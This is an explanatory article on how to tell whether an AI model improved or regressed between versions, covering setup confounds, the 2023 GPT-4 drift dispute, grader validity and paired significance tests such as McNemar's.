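# How to tell whether an AI model improved or regressed between versions

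## What a claim about a changed model asserts

Developers release large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in successive versions. A version is a set of weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds) released under a name or a date. Developers, customers and independent testers compare versions mainly by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If the score changes between versions, the model may have improved or regressed. But the test, the software around the model, or chance can also change a score, sometimes by more than a new release does.

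Suppose a benchmark has 200 programming tasks. Version A solves 140 of them (70%), and Version B, released a few months later, solves 136 (68%). Somebody posts that the model got worse at programming.

### What produced the two scores

At least eight things went into each number:

- The weights.

- The serving stack: the hardware, numerical precision and software that run the weights and return answers. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran identical weights through six pieces of serving software, with the same prompts and hardware. One small reasoning model scored anywhere from 61.87% to 78.47% on a set of school mathematics problems. A larger model moved by less than a tenth of a point on the same problems, so the effect is real but far from uniform.

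- The system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that a model receives ahead of the user's request.

- The scaffold, also called a harness: the program around a model that gives it prompts, tools and memory. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite results for Claude Opus 4.5 on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro. It solved 45.9% of the tasks under a standardised scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own.

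- The effort setting, which decides how much a model reasons before it answers. Sometimes the setting never arrives. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, a practical account from a research group that runs many benchmarks, describes one cloud provider that did not receive the correct setting from an intermediary service, so that all three effort levels performed the same.

- The task set, including any tasks that dropped out. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, as Epoch AI notes, because of trouble with the infrastructure.

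- The grader, which is whatever decides if an answer counts as correct or as an instance of a behaviour: a suite of software tests, a person, or another model. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, stored one set of answers and then applied three different rules for finding the final number in the text. Accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37% on the very same answers.

- Random sampling. A model usually draws each next piece of text from a probability distribution, so two runs on one task can end differently. On a science test of 198 questions, Epoch AI saw averages between 74% and 80% for one model across different prompts and sampling settings, and about as much spread when it repeated a single setup.

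In another comparison, Verma changed only the maximum length of an answer, from 8 tokens (word fragments) to 1,024, and the same model's score rose from 0.08% to 93.18%. Nobody would seriously test a model with a limit of 8 tokens, but a careless tester might well leave a limit of 256 in place. At that limit the score was still only 51.55%, because the limit cut off more than half of the answers.

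Someone who writes that version B got worse attributes the four missing tasks to its weights, and more narrowly to the programming ability those weights give. They also rule out every other explanation on the list, usually without having checked.

### The difference as a sum

Suppose that programming ability has a true level P, on the same percentage scale as the score. Let I be the amount by which this particular test and setup push a version's score above or below P on average, and let e be the chance error of a single run. Each score S is then P + I + e, and subtracting A's score from B's gives

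S(B) − S(A) = [P(B) − P(A)] + [I(B) − I(A)] + [e(B) − e(A)]

or, in words,

observed difference = change in the property + change in the instrument or setup + chance error.

In the invented case the left side is −2. Ability may have stayed level while a new scaffold lowered the score by two points. Or ability may have risen by three points while the grader rejected B's new way of formatting answers, which lowered the score by five. We can't tell from the two scores alone, because the equation has three unknowns. More tasks and repeated runs shrink the chance term, and standard errors and paired tests estimate how much of it remains. Using an identical setup for both versions shrinks the instrument term.

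An identical setup does not always bring the instrument term to zero, because one setup can treat two versions differently. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a test of database queries in which a newer model seemed to improve. The model had started adding a clause that caps the number of rows a query returns, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once an Anthropic engineer fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared. Errors in the setup can also lower a model's score. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Claude Opus 4.5 fails a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

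Statisticians call such a dependence an interaction, and Zhang and colleagues include a separate term for it when they split the variation in scores between models and harnesses. They argue that a harness that makes a model check its own work helps an overconfident model more than a cautious one. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of language models on medical tasks, also separates out the variation between repeated runs. In the sum above, the instrument term includes the interaction.

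### Capability and behaviour

The property P can be a capability, which is something a model can do, such as proving a theorem. It can also be a behaviour, which is something a model tends to do, such as agreeing with a user who is plainly wrong. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction and calls the tendencies propensities.

A model's capabilities and behaviour can change separately. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay on a 2023 dispute, explains why. A chatbot gets its capabilities from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage. Developers then fine-tune it, which is cheaper and often repeated. Fine-tuning shapes the chatbot's behaviour and can bring out or suppress a capability. The division is less clear now than in 2023 because developers have moved much of the training for mathematics and programming into the later stage. But a model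 that has stopped giving a certain kind of answer may still be able to give it.

A lost capability is harder to demonstrate than a new one. A correct solution shows that the model can solve the task, if the tester has ruled out leaked answers and loopholes, but a failure shows only that the model did not solve it on that occasion. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) calls having a capability "competence" and successfully displaying it "performance". If version B scores lower on a programming test, it may have lost some skill, or it may have started asking clarifying questions that the grader counts as failures.

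*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) presents benchmarks for four tendencies, including risk aversion and making claims beyond what the model knows. Among systems with similar capabilities, task performance varied predictably with these tendencies. A score on a capability benchmark therefore partly reflects behaviour.

Whether a claim is about a capability or a behaviour also determines what a fair comparison looks like. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the government AI evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends the same scoring rules in every comparison but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to learn what each model can do. A prompt that suits one version but confuses the other is a poor test of what the second can do. The tester then has to equalise elicitation, the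 work of getting a model to perform at its best. For a behaviour, the circumstances are part of what is measured, so both versions should face the same ones.

### How much a claim asserts

The weakest claim is that the score changed, which is true for A and B. The claim that the property changed is stronger because it also asserts that neither the setup nor chance can explain the gap. A claim that names a cause is stronger still, as when users allege that a provider has lowered numerical precision to save money. Supporting it requires a comparison in which only that cause varies.

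*IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing AI systems as businesses access them, illustrates how a gap in scores can be weak evidence of a real difference and weaker evidence of its cause. It compares two endpoints (addresses at which a service answers requests) with the same declared weights and precision. One scored 82.54 and the other 77.38. The 95% interval for the difference, a range that allows for chance, ran from 0.11 to 10.60, so it only just excluded zero. Even if the gap was real, *IBIB* does not attribute it to the serving route, because the two tests also differed in how the tester gained access, the generation of the harness and the software that read the model's tool calls.

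Developers of closed-weight models don't release the weights, so an outsider can never test them apart from the stack that serves them. *IBIB* concludes that a model-only score for such models "is not available at all". An outsider can show that the answers changed, but usually only the provider can establish whether the weights or the serving stack caused the change.

### What the tester must hold fixed

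Most claims compare a successor with its predecessor, as with A and B. The tester should change only the weights and keep the tasks, grader, scaffold, system prompt, effort setting and, as far as possible, serving stack the same. Relying on default settings can easily break this rule. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its *Changelog* noted that reasoning effort now defaulted to medium, so anyone who left the setting blank on both the old model and the new one risked comparing different amounts of reasoning. Where two versions expect different prompt formats, Verma recommends saying whether the tester used identical prompts, for a controlled comparison, or each version's native format, to compare what users would get in practice.

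A different claim is that a product has changed while keeping the same name, as when a user says it is worse this week than last. This claim compares two dates, so the tester has to freeze everything on the testing side, including the scaffold and the grader, and needs a measurement from before the alleged change, which disappointed users seldom have. Anything on the provider's side may still vary, and a drop in the score does not show which part changed. Some of these changes are public. In February 2026 OpenAI reworked its serving stack so that GPT-5.2 ran about 40% faster, with the weights unchanged. In March it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 received images and told developers that quality might improve for some uses.

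The third kind of claim is about a trend, for instance that programming ability has risen steadily over two years of releases. It requires a common scale, which means either the same tasks and graders throughout or different tests linked through shared tasks or shared models. It also requires a consistent policy on scaffolds and effort, and a rule for which releases count, because a line through the best model at each date will differ from a line through every model released. Epoch AI runs its own evaluations with consistent, documented settings across models, but its collection also includes results from leaderboards and other outside sources. Anyone who draws one line through both kinds of result should first check that the settings match.

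### Names, snapshots and retired models

All of these comparisons require the tester to know which version answered. A snapshot is a version that the provider promises to keep fixed and that users can call by its date or an equally exact name. Other names are pointers that the provider can redirect to a different version.

A model's name does not always show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or can be moved to a newer one. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot, while the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent snapshot of that model. Anthropic dropped the dates with the next generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, even though its name has the same form as claude-sonnet-4-5. Google switches its "latest" Gemini names to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI announced a new model behind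 the name chat-latest on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026, yet it still calls chat-latest a snapshot. A researcher who tested chat-latest after the 5 May release and again in late August, looking for a silent change, would have been comparing the original model with one from three releases later.

Even a true snapshot doesn't fix everything that affects a model's behavior. Anthropic commits to not changing the weights or configuration behind a model's name, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can still change. If a stable model starts to behave differently, Anthropic's documentation lists an infrastructure update as the most likely cause. Outsiders have few ways to verify Anthropic's account.

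Snapshots also expire. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* criticized OpenAI in 2023 for maintaining them for only a few months. Pointers can be just as short-lived. OpenAI released gpt-5.3-chat-latest on 3 March 2026 and pointed the name at a newer model on 16 March. It notified developers on 8 May, according to its *Deprecations* page, and set the shutdown for 10 August.

After a company shuts down a model, nobody outside the company can run it again. Testers who stored its answers can still regrade them if the old grader turns out to be faulty, which is one good reason to follow the advice of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to keep full logs. But they cannot give the model new tasks, a better scaffold or a higher effort setting. Models with openly published weights are a partial exception, since anyone can keep a copy, although an exact rerun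 also needs the old serving software. For closed models, it is best to compare A with B while the provider still offers both, because a tester who doubts the 70% after A is shut down cannot measure it again.

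## Whether the score measures the property: the 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* The comparison was better controlled than those behind most claims of decline, because OpenAI still offered all four snapshots and each received the same prompts at the same settings. The paper's first draft reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%.

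A fall of 95 points on 500 questions is too large to be chance, and the setup had not changed. But the score did not measure the property it was supposed to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that where validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. A change in the score may be irrelevant or misleading for the same reason.

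The draft reached people who already suspected a decline. Users had been complaining on OpenAI's forum since May, according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities*, and an OpenAI vice-president had replied that people who use a model more heavily notice more of its faults. After the draft appeared, headlines announced that ChatGPT was getting stupider. However, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced the June snapshots on 13 June and called them the first update to these models, so a difference between the snapshots can't explain complaints made in May unless the ChatGPT product was already running a version that developers could not yet call.

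### Five hundred primes

Every question in the test had the form "Is 17077 a prime number?", followed by an instruction to think step by step and then answer yes or no. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. On such a set, a program that always answers yes scores 100% and one that always answers no scores 0%, even though neither can test whether a number is prime.

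A little algebra shows what the test did measure. Let π be the share of primes in the test set, and suppose that a model answers "prime" with probability q without regard to the number. Its expected accuracy is

πq + (1 − π)(1 − q).

This reduces to q when π = 1, as in the first draft, so the score is how often the model says "prime". When π = ½, the expression equals ½ for every q, so a model that guesses gets 50% however often it says "prime", and a change in that frequency can't be mistaken for a change in skill.

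Narayanan and Kapoor then tested all four snapshots on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes and in the same range as the original set, 1,000 to 20,000. They excluded numbers with a factor below 30 so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called these numbers prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the March version's written reasoning and found that it often listed every divisor to check, checked none of them, and declared the number prime. They suspected that the later model had been fine-tuned on more composites and that this had changed its default answer.

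The one-sided set came from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), by Zhang, Press and colleagues, who wanted to study how models justify wrong answers. They used only primes so that every mistake would come with a specific false factorisation they could check. The set works well for that purpose, but it became misleading when other researchers reused it to measure accuracy.

### The revised test

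The paper's August revision added 500 composite numbers, drawn at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. On the enlarged test set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% between versions, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The table compares GPT-4's results with those of three simple rules.

| Responder | 500 primes | 500 composites | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
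| Always answers "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Answers "composite" if the last digit is even or 5, otherwise "prime" | 100% | about 67% | about 84% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The March figure for composites is a reconstruction based on the assumption that the March score on primes stayed at the first draft's 97.6%, just as the June score stayed at 2.4%.

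The June version's results are almost the same as the second rule's. The March version did better than guessing, but a model could score 84% with very little arithmetic, because about two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. Chen and colleagues observe that the March version got numbers divisible by 2 or 5 right. It got 4323 wrong after writing that dividing by 3 leaves a remainder, which is false. The match with the last-digit rule may be partly a coincidence. Still, using that rule would explain why the March version looked competent on random composites but did very badly on the harder ones that Narayanan and Kapoor chose. On a balanced set, a model can't score well by always giving the same answer, but it can by using other shortcuts, such as checking the last digit.

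Chen and colleagues attribute much of the fall to the instruction to think step by step. The March version followed it and wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote 3.9, about the length of "[No]". Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so the gap shrank from 33 points to 8.6.

The best evidence in "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" comes from a second mathematical task, which the first draft did not include. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1 + 9 = 10 and 1 + 0 = 1. The models had to count the happy numbers in short intervals, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. The June version mostly answered that the interval held one happy number. Since that answer scored so low, giving a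 constant answer can't explain the March result. The criticism that the models only pretended to calculate is persuasive for the primes, but it doesn't apply to this task.

Without the step-by-step instruction, however, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%. Neither could reliably count happy numbers without writing out the steps, and the March version's advantage came from doing so. The June version may have lost the ability to work through the steps, or only the habit. To find out, one could reword the prompt until it wrote out its steps and then compare the two versions again. Neither the paper nor the reply reports such a test. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor said that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the capability. That is plausible, but nobody had shown it for these two tasks.

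### Correct code that would not run

The dispute over the programming result is easier to resolve. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and told them to produce only code. The researchers submitted each reply unedited to the site's automatic judge, which runs the code against tests. The judge accepted 52% of GPT-4's replies in March and 10% in June.

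The June version had begun to wrap its code in three backticks and the word "python". A chat window displays code marked this way in a formatted box, but a Python interpreter treats the marks as a syntax error. Removing everything except the code left the March score at 52% and raised the June score to 70%. Using the sum from the previous section, the observed change of −42 points consists of +18 for the correctness of the code and −60 for the way the grader treated the new format. Fifty problems are too few to establish the 18-point gain, but the results give no sign that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

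The revised paper counts a reply as executable only if it also passes the judge's tests, as a reader of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology pointed out. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay appears in that newsletter, therefore overstated the fault when they complained that the study did not evaluate whether the code was correct. The unedited score did depend on correctness, but it could not distinguish bad code from good code with a line of punctuation around it.

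A strict format can also make a model appear to improve. In another of the study's tasks, GPT-4 answered questions by searching Wikipedia through a scaffold called LangChain, which accepted replies only in a particular format. Its score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one example in the paper, the March version had found the right answer, but LangChain could not parse the reply and returned an error. An unknown part of the rise therefore came from better compliance with the format rather than better research skill.

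Even the paper's test of instruction-following has this weakness. The test asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no inside square brackets, and measured compliance fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June. The June version did use the brackets, but it wrote the answer with a capital letter, which the scoring counted as disobedience. Other results better support the paper's explanation that GPT-4 followed fewer instructions. When told not to say "sorry" or mention being an AI, it complied on 74% of sensitive questions in March and 19% in June. Its compliance with three simple formatting instructions barely changed when each was given alone, but fell for some combinations, by 24 percentage points in one case. These results support a decline on some instructions, but not the near-total collapse suggested by the bracket test.

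### A regression for whom?

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a change in behaviour can affect users in much the same way as a lost capability, since a workflow built around one version may stop working with the next. For example, when OpenAI redirected the general name "gpt-4" to the June version on 27 June, a program that called that name and ran the replies directly would have started failing on most easy problems, although the code inside the replies was at least as good as before. In an update on 20 July, OpenAI acknowledged that a new version may do worse on some tasks, and it kept the March snapshots available until at least June 2024.

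The public comments of James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, were more careful than the headlines. He told Fortune (2023) that the paper's main message was that such drifts happen and people should monitor them. He told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to tell in general whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse.

The paper is convincing on that narrower claim, and one of its checks is worth copying. The researchers gave each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice, and the answers differed between runs 2.8% of the time for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, far more than repetition alone produces. GPT-4's response rate on the same survey fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. That drop would be a regression for a pollster using the model to simulate respondents, but not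 for a developer who would rather it didn't give opinions.

The data do not support the popular reading that GPT-4 had become less capable overall. They also do not show whether OpenAI had cut quality to save computing costs, as was rumoured, and co-author Matei Zaharia confirmed that he and his colleagues were not suggesting it had.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

The GPT-4 graders mostly erred by rejecting good work. A grader can also err by accepting bad work, which makes a rising score doubtful. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source software. Its automatic grader accepts any patch (a proposed change to the code) that passes a set of tests, but in practice a patch must satisfy the project's maintainers, who decide what enters the code.

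METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. As a baseline, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. Because maintainers' judgments are noisy, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

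On this scale, the maintainers' scores were about 24 points below the automatic ones, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 2.7. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some broke other code or failed to fix the problem, and others were merely badly written. METR doesn't interpret this as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets to revise.

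A grader that scores every version too high by the same amount does not distort a comparison between them. It overstates the improvement only if it overrates newer versions more, and METR's evidence for that is weak. The automatic score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, and it was negative in one of the three projects.

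The two graders can still give quite different results for a single step between versions. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly changed. But many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, which was real progress and raised the benchmark score.

*Are LLMs not getting better?* (2026), a blog post, overcorrects by concluding from the maintainers' merge rates alone that models had not improved at programming for over a year. Its author fitted different lines to all but one data point at a time and compared how well they predicted the missing point. A flat line did better than METR's gentle slope, but it also did better than a line with a step up in late 2024, when the author thinks models may have improved. Five models are too few for this comparison to establish much. Commenters added that the sample mixes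 flagship models with cheaper ones and stops at Claude Sonnet 4.5, before what many programmers considered a marked improvement.

A more direct remedy is to build the maintainers' standards into the grader. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, in which maintainers of open-source projects wrote the criteria for each task. A patch scores zero if it fails any criterion the maintainer requires for accepting it. The designers also tried to avoid the 2023 mistake of failing GPT-4's code over its form. When a correct solution differs from what the tests expect only in its function names or error messages, a language model adapts the tests to fit it. This makes the grader less sensitive to form, but the score then depends partly on another model's judgement.

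## Testing the difference between two versions

Most reported changes between versions are only a few points, unlike GPT-4's sharp drop on prime numbers, and chance could plausibly explain changes that small. The statistical tools for checking this are old, but testers of language models use them inconsistently, according to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of the methods. These tools address only the chance term in the sum from the first section, so a drop caused by a faulty grader can still be highly statistically significant.

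### Standard errors

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, of which the old version solves 700 (70%) and the new version 680 (68%). Treat the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks. If a version would solve a share p of the whole pool, each task in the sample is like a toss of a coin that lands heads with probability p. One toss has variance p(1 − p), and the average of N independent tosses has variance p(1 − p)/N. The standard error is the square root of that:

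SE = √( p(1 − p) / N )

The standard error is 1.45 points for the old version and 1.48 for the new one. An interval extending 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score contains the true value in about 95% of samples, so the old version's 95% interval runs from 67.2% to 72.8%.

When two scores are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, so the standard error of the difference here is √(1.45² + 1.48²), or about 2.1 points. The observed drop of 2 points is less than one standard error, and its 95% interval runs from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 2.1, so this analysis shows no evidence of a change.

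But the two scores are not independent, because both versions attempted the same tasks and a hard task tends to be hard for both. A paired comparison takes advantage of this. Score each task −1 if the new version lost it, +1 if the new version gained it, and 0 if nothing changed. The average of these numbers is the difference between the two scores. If L is the share of tasks lost and G the share gained, the standard error is

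SE = √( (L + G − (L − G)²) / N ) ≈ √( flip rate / N )

where the flip rate is L + G. Say the new version lost 60 tasks and gained 40. The flip rate is 10%, the standard error is 1.0 point, and the same 2-point drop is now two standard errors from zero.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in noise because it needs the results for each task but no extra runs. The unpaired formula is right when the two versions' successes are unrelated. In that case, about 428 of the 1,000 tasks would flip, and both formulas would give 2.1 points.

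### Counting only the flips

The statistician Quinn McNemar observed in 1947 that only the disagreements matter when deciding whether two proportions from the same sample differ. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts his test to look specifically for losses, the tasks that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The tester discards every task on which the versions agree. If the versions are equally good, each remaining task is as likely to be a loss as a gain. The p-value is the probability of getting at least the observed number of losses if a fair coin toss decided each of those tasks.

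If the two versions were equally good, the new one would have at least 60 losses among 100 flips about 3% of the time, which gives a p-value of 0.028. This is not the probability that the versions are equally good, which the test cannot provide. Kübler and colleagues call this the exact one-sided McNemar test because it uses the binomial distribution without approximation. A one-sided test suits someone who decided beforehand to look only for a drop. Someone who would also have reported a rise should double the p-value, to 0.057.

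Now suppose the new version lost 160 tasks and gained 140. The scores are still 70% and 68%, but the paired standard error is 1.7 points and the exact p-value is about 0.14, so the drop is no longer good evidence of a regression. A reader who sees only the averages can't tell the two cases apart, which is a good reason for developers to publish results for each task.

The test also applies to the example in the first section, where version A solved 140 of 200 tasks and version B solved 136. The strongest possible evidence against B is four losses and no gains, which has a p-value of 1/16, or 0.0625. Any other pattern with the same totals is weaker evidence, so the posted claim that B got worse could not have reached the usual 5% threshold with those scores.

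### How much pairing helps

Pairing removes more noise when two models succeed on the same tasks, so it helps most when the models are nearly identical. Kübler and colleagues tested this case with two Llama models and one Mistral model on six benchmarks totaling 25,282 items. They used only 20,282 items for the larger Llama model, which has 70 billion parameters, because a parsing fault had pushed its mathematics score close to zero.

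The researchers began with the smaller Llama, which has 8 billion parameters, and made four changes that in theory don't affect a model's quality. They ran the same command again, switched to different serving software, used one graphics processor instead of eight, and used another type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers flipped between right and wrong, because rounding errors can change an answer even when random sampling is off. In the plain rerun, 163 answers went from right to wrong and 168 went from wrong to right, nearly all of them on mathematics problems. None of the four changes produced a significant loss.

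The model scored about 42%. Two unrelated models with that score would disagree on about 49% of the items, but only 1.3% of the items flipped in the rerun. At that rate, comparing the runs item by item makes the standard error of the difference six times smaller than treating them as independent.

Successive releases differ far more. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Both models again scored a little over 40%, but judging by the paper's counts, about 26% of the answers switched between right and wrong. At that rate, pairing reduces the standard error by only about a quarter, which is still worth doing but can't make a small benchmark sensitive.

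Outsiders often have only the two average scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for this case, based on comparisons between every pair of models on many benchmarks. When two models have similar accuracy p, the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score, which implies a flip rate of about p(1 − p). In the 1,000-task example, that gives a flip rate of 21% and a standard error of 1.4 points, so a reader who knew only the averages should not have taken the 2-point drop as strong evidence of a regression.

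The rule also fits Sheng and Lu's data fairly well. For the three MMLU-Pro updates that changed accuracy by about 2 points or less, it predicts flip rates of 24%, 22% and 20%, and the actual rates were about 26%, 18% and 17%. The rule is less reliable for multiple-choice tests on which models do little better than guessing, and it would badly overstate the noise between two ways of serving the same weights.

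A high flip rate does not by itself show that a model got worse. Kübler and colleagues also tested quantised models, which store or process numbers with fewer bits to reduce running costs. Storing the small Llama's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits flipped 9.0% of its answers, with 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains, for a net loss of 0.79 points (p < 0.0001). A different 8-bit method flipped almost as many answers, 8.7%, but the losses and gains nearly balanced, at 1,095 and 1,106. Both flip rates exceed the 5% that an earlier proposal treated as a sign of degradation.

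### Several benchmarks at once

A new version commonly rises on some benchmarks and falls on others. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways of combining the results:

- The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all the benchmarks and treats them as one large test. It is the most sensitive when a loss is spread evenly, but large benchmarks dominate it.

- The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the largest drop relative to its own standard error. It then simulates fair coin tosses for every benchmark, to see how often the largest drop would be that extreme by chance. It works best when the damage is confined to one area.

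- Fisher's method calculates a p-value for each benchmark, adds up their logarithms and multiplies the total by −2. If nothing has changed, the result follows a known distribution (chi-squared, with two degrees of freedom per benchmark). Its sensitivity usually lies between that of the other two.

The paper's most striking claim is that these tests can detect a loss of 0.3 points. It rests on the large Llama with the 8-bit working memory:

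| Benchmark | Items | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 5,761 | 118 | 120 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1,192 | 14 | 6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 541 | 5 | 8 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 12,032 | 310 | 254 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 756 | 6 | 7 |
| All | 20,282 | 453 | 395 |

The net loss is 58 items, or 0.29 points. The unpaired standard error would be about 0.49 points, too large to detect a loss of this size, while the paired standard error is 0.14 points. The p-value is 0.025 with the pooled test, 0.046 with the max-drop test and 0.076 with Fisher's method.

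Kübler and colleagues count a loss as significant if any of the three p-values falls below 5%. They acknowledge that this could raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%, though it was usually lower in their simulations. They also tested 13 compressed models, so one borderline result is not surprising. If the threshold were divided by three to allow for the multiple tests, the 0.3-point loss would not be significant. I would call it suggestive rather than established. The evidence is much stronger for the same model's 0.61-point loss under another 8-bit method, with 485 losses, 362 gains and a pooled p-value of about 0.00001.

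The pooled test is the wrong choice for the small Llama. Storing the model's weights in 8 bits lowered its overall score by only 0.11 points, and the pooled p-value was 0.21. But on GPQA, the 8-bit version got 17 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and got 4 right that the original had missed. The max-drop test gave a p-value of 0.014. A developer who cared about scientific questions would want to repeat the comparison on new ones.

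Wang prefers to divide the difference on each benchmark by its standard error, then combine the resulting z-scores, weighting each by how much the benchmark matters. A plain average of percentages gives a noisy benchmark of about 100 tasks the same weight as a precise one of 10,000, so it can be less informative than the larger benchmark alone.

These p-values are valid only if the tester planned a single comparison. Someone who repeats the comparison every week, or runs it several times and keeps the best result, will get false alarms more than the stated 5% of the time.

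### Noise from the answers and noise from the tasks

A version that solves a task on one attempt may fail it on the next, which Wang calls prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of tasks, since another equally good set might have suited one of the versions better.

Let a be the probability that the old version solves a given task and b the probability that the new one does. If each version answers each of N tasks K times, the variance of the difference between their average scores is

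[ Var(b − a) + ( mean of a(1 − a) + mean of b(1 − b) ) / K ] / N

Var(b − a) is the data noise, which stays the same however often the models answer. The part divided by K is the prediction noise, and averaging over repeated answers reduces it. Pairing reduces the data noise because a and b tend to rise and fall together from task to task.

Wang works out the combined effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, with models that solve about half of them:

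| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per task | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per task | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Averaging helps a lot because prediction noise usually exceeds data noise once the comparison is paired. Prediction noise was about twice as large as data noise on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that models answered about 1,000 times each. Wang also compared two models in training that had started from the same checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified, where prediction noise was about six times as large as data noise. With one answer per task, the difference between the two models was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

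Scores for AI agents, which take many steps to finish a task, vary enough between runs to affect published claims. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two scaffolds. The score of the same model in the same scaffold varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation between runs exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove random sampling. Many papers report gains of 2 or 3 points from a single run.

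*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis for the same benchmark in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36. Those figures match what a standard deviation of 1.5 points would give if prediction noise were the only noise, so they apply only to claims about those 500 tasks. That may be enough for a company that uses the tasks as its own regression suite, but a claim about general programming ability must also account for data noise, which rerunning the tasks does not reduce.

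Testers sometimes lower the temperature to get steadier scores. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour being tested and can turn prediction noise into data noise. Averaging repeated answers removes prediction noise but not data noise. Wang measured this shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise dominated at 0.2, while the total barely changed.

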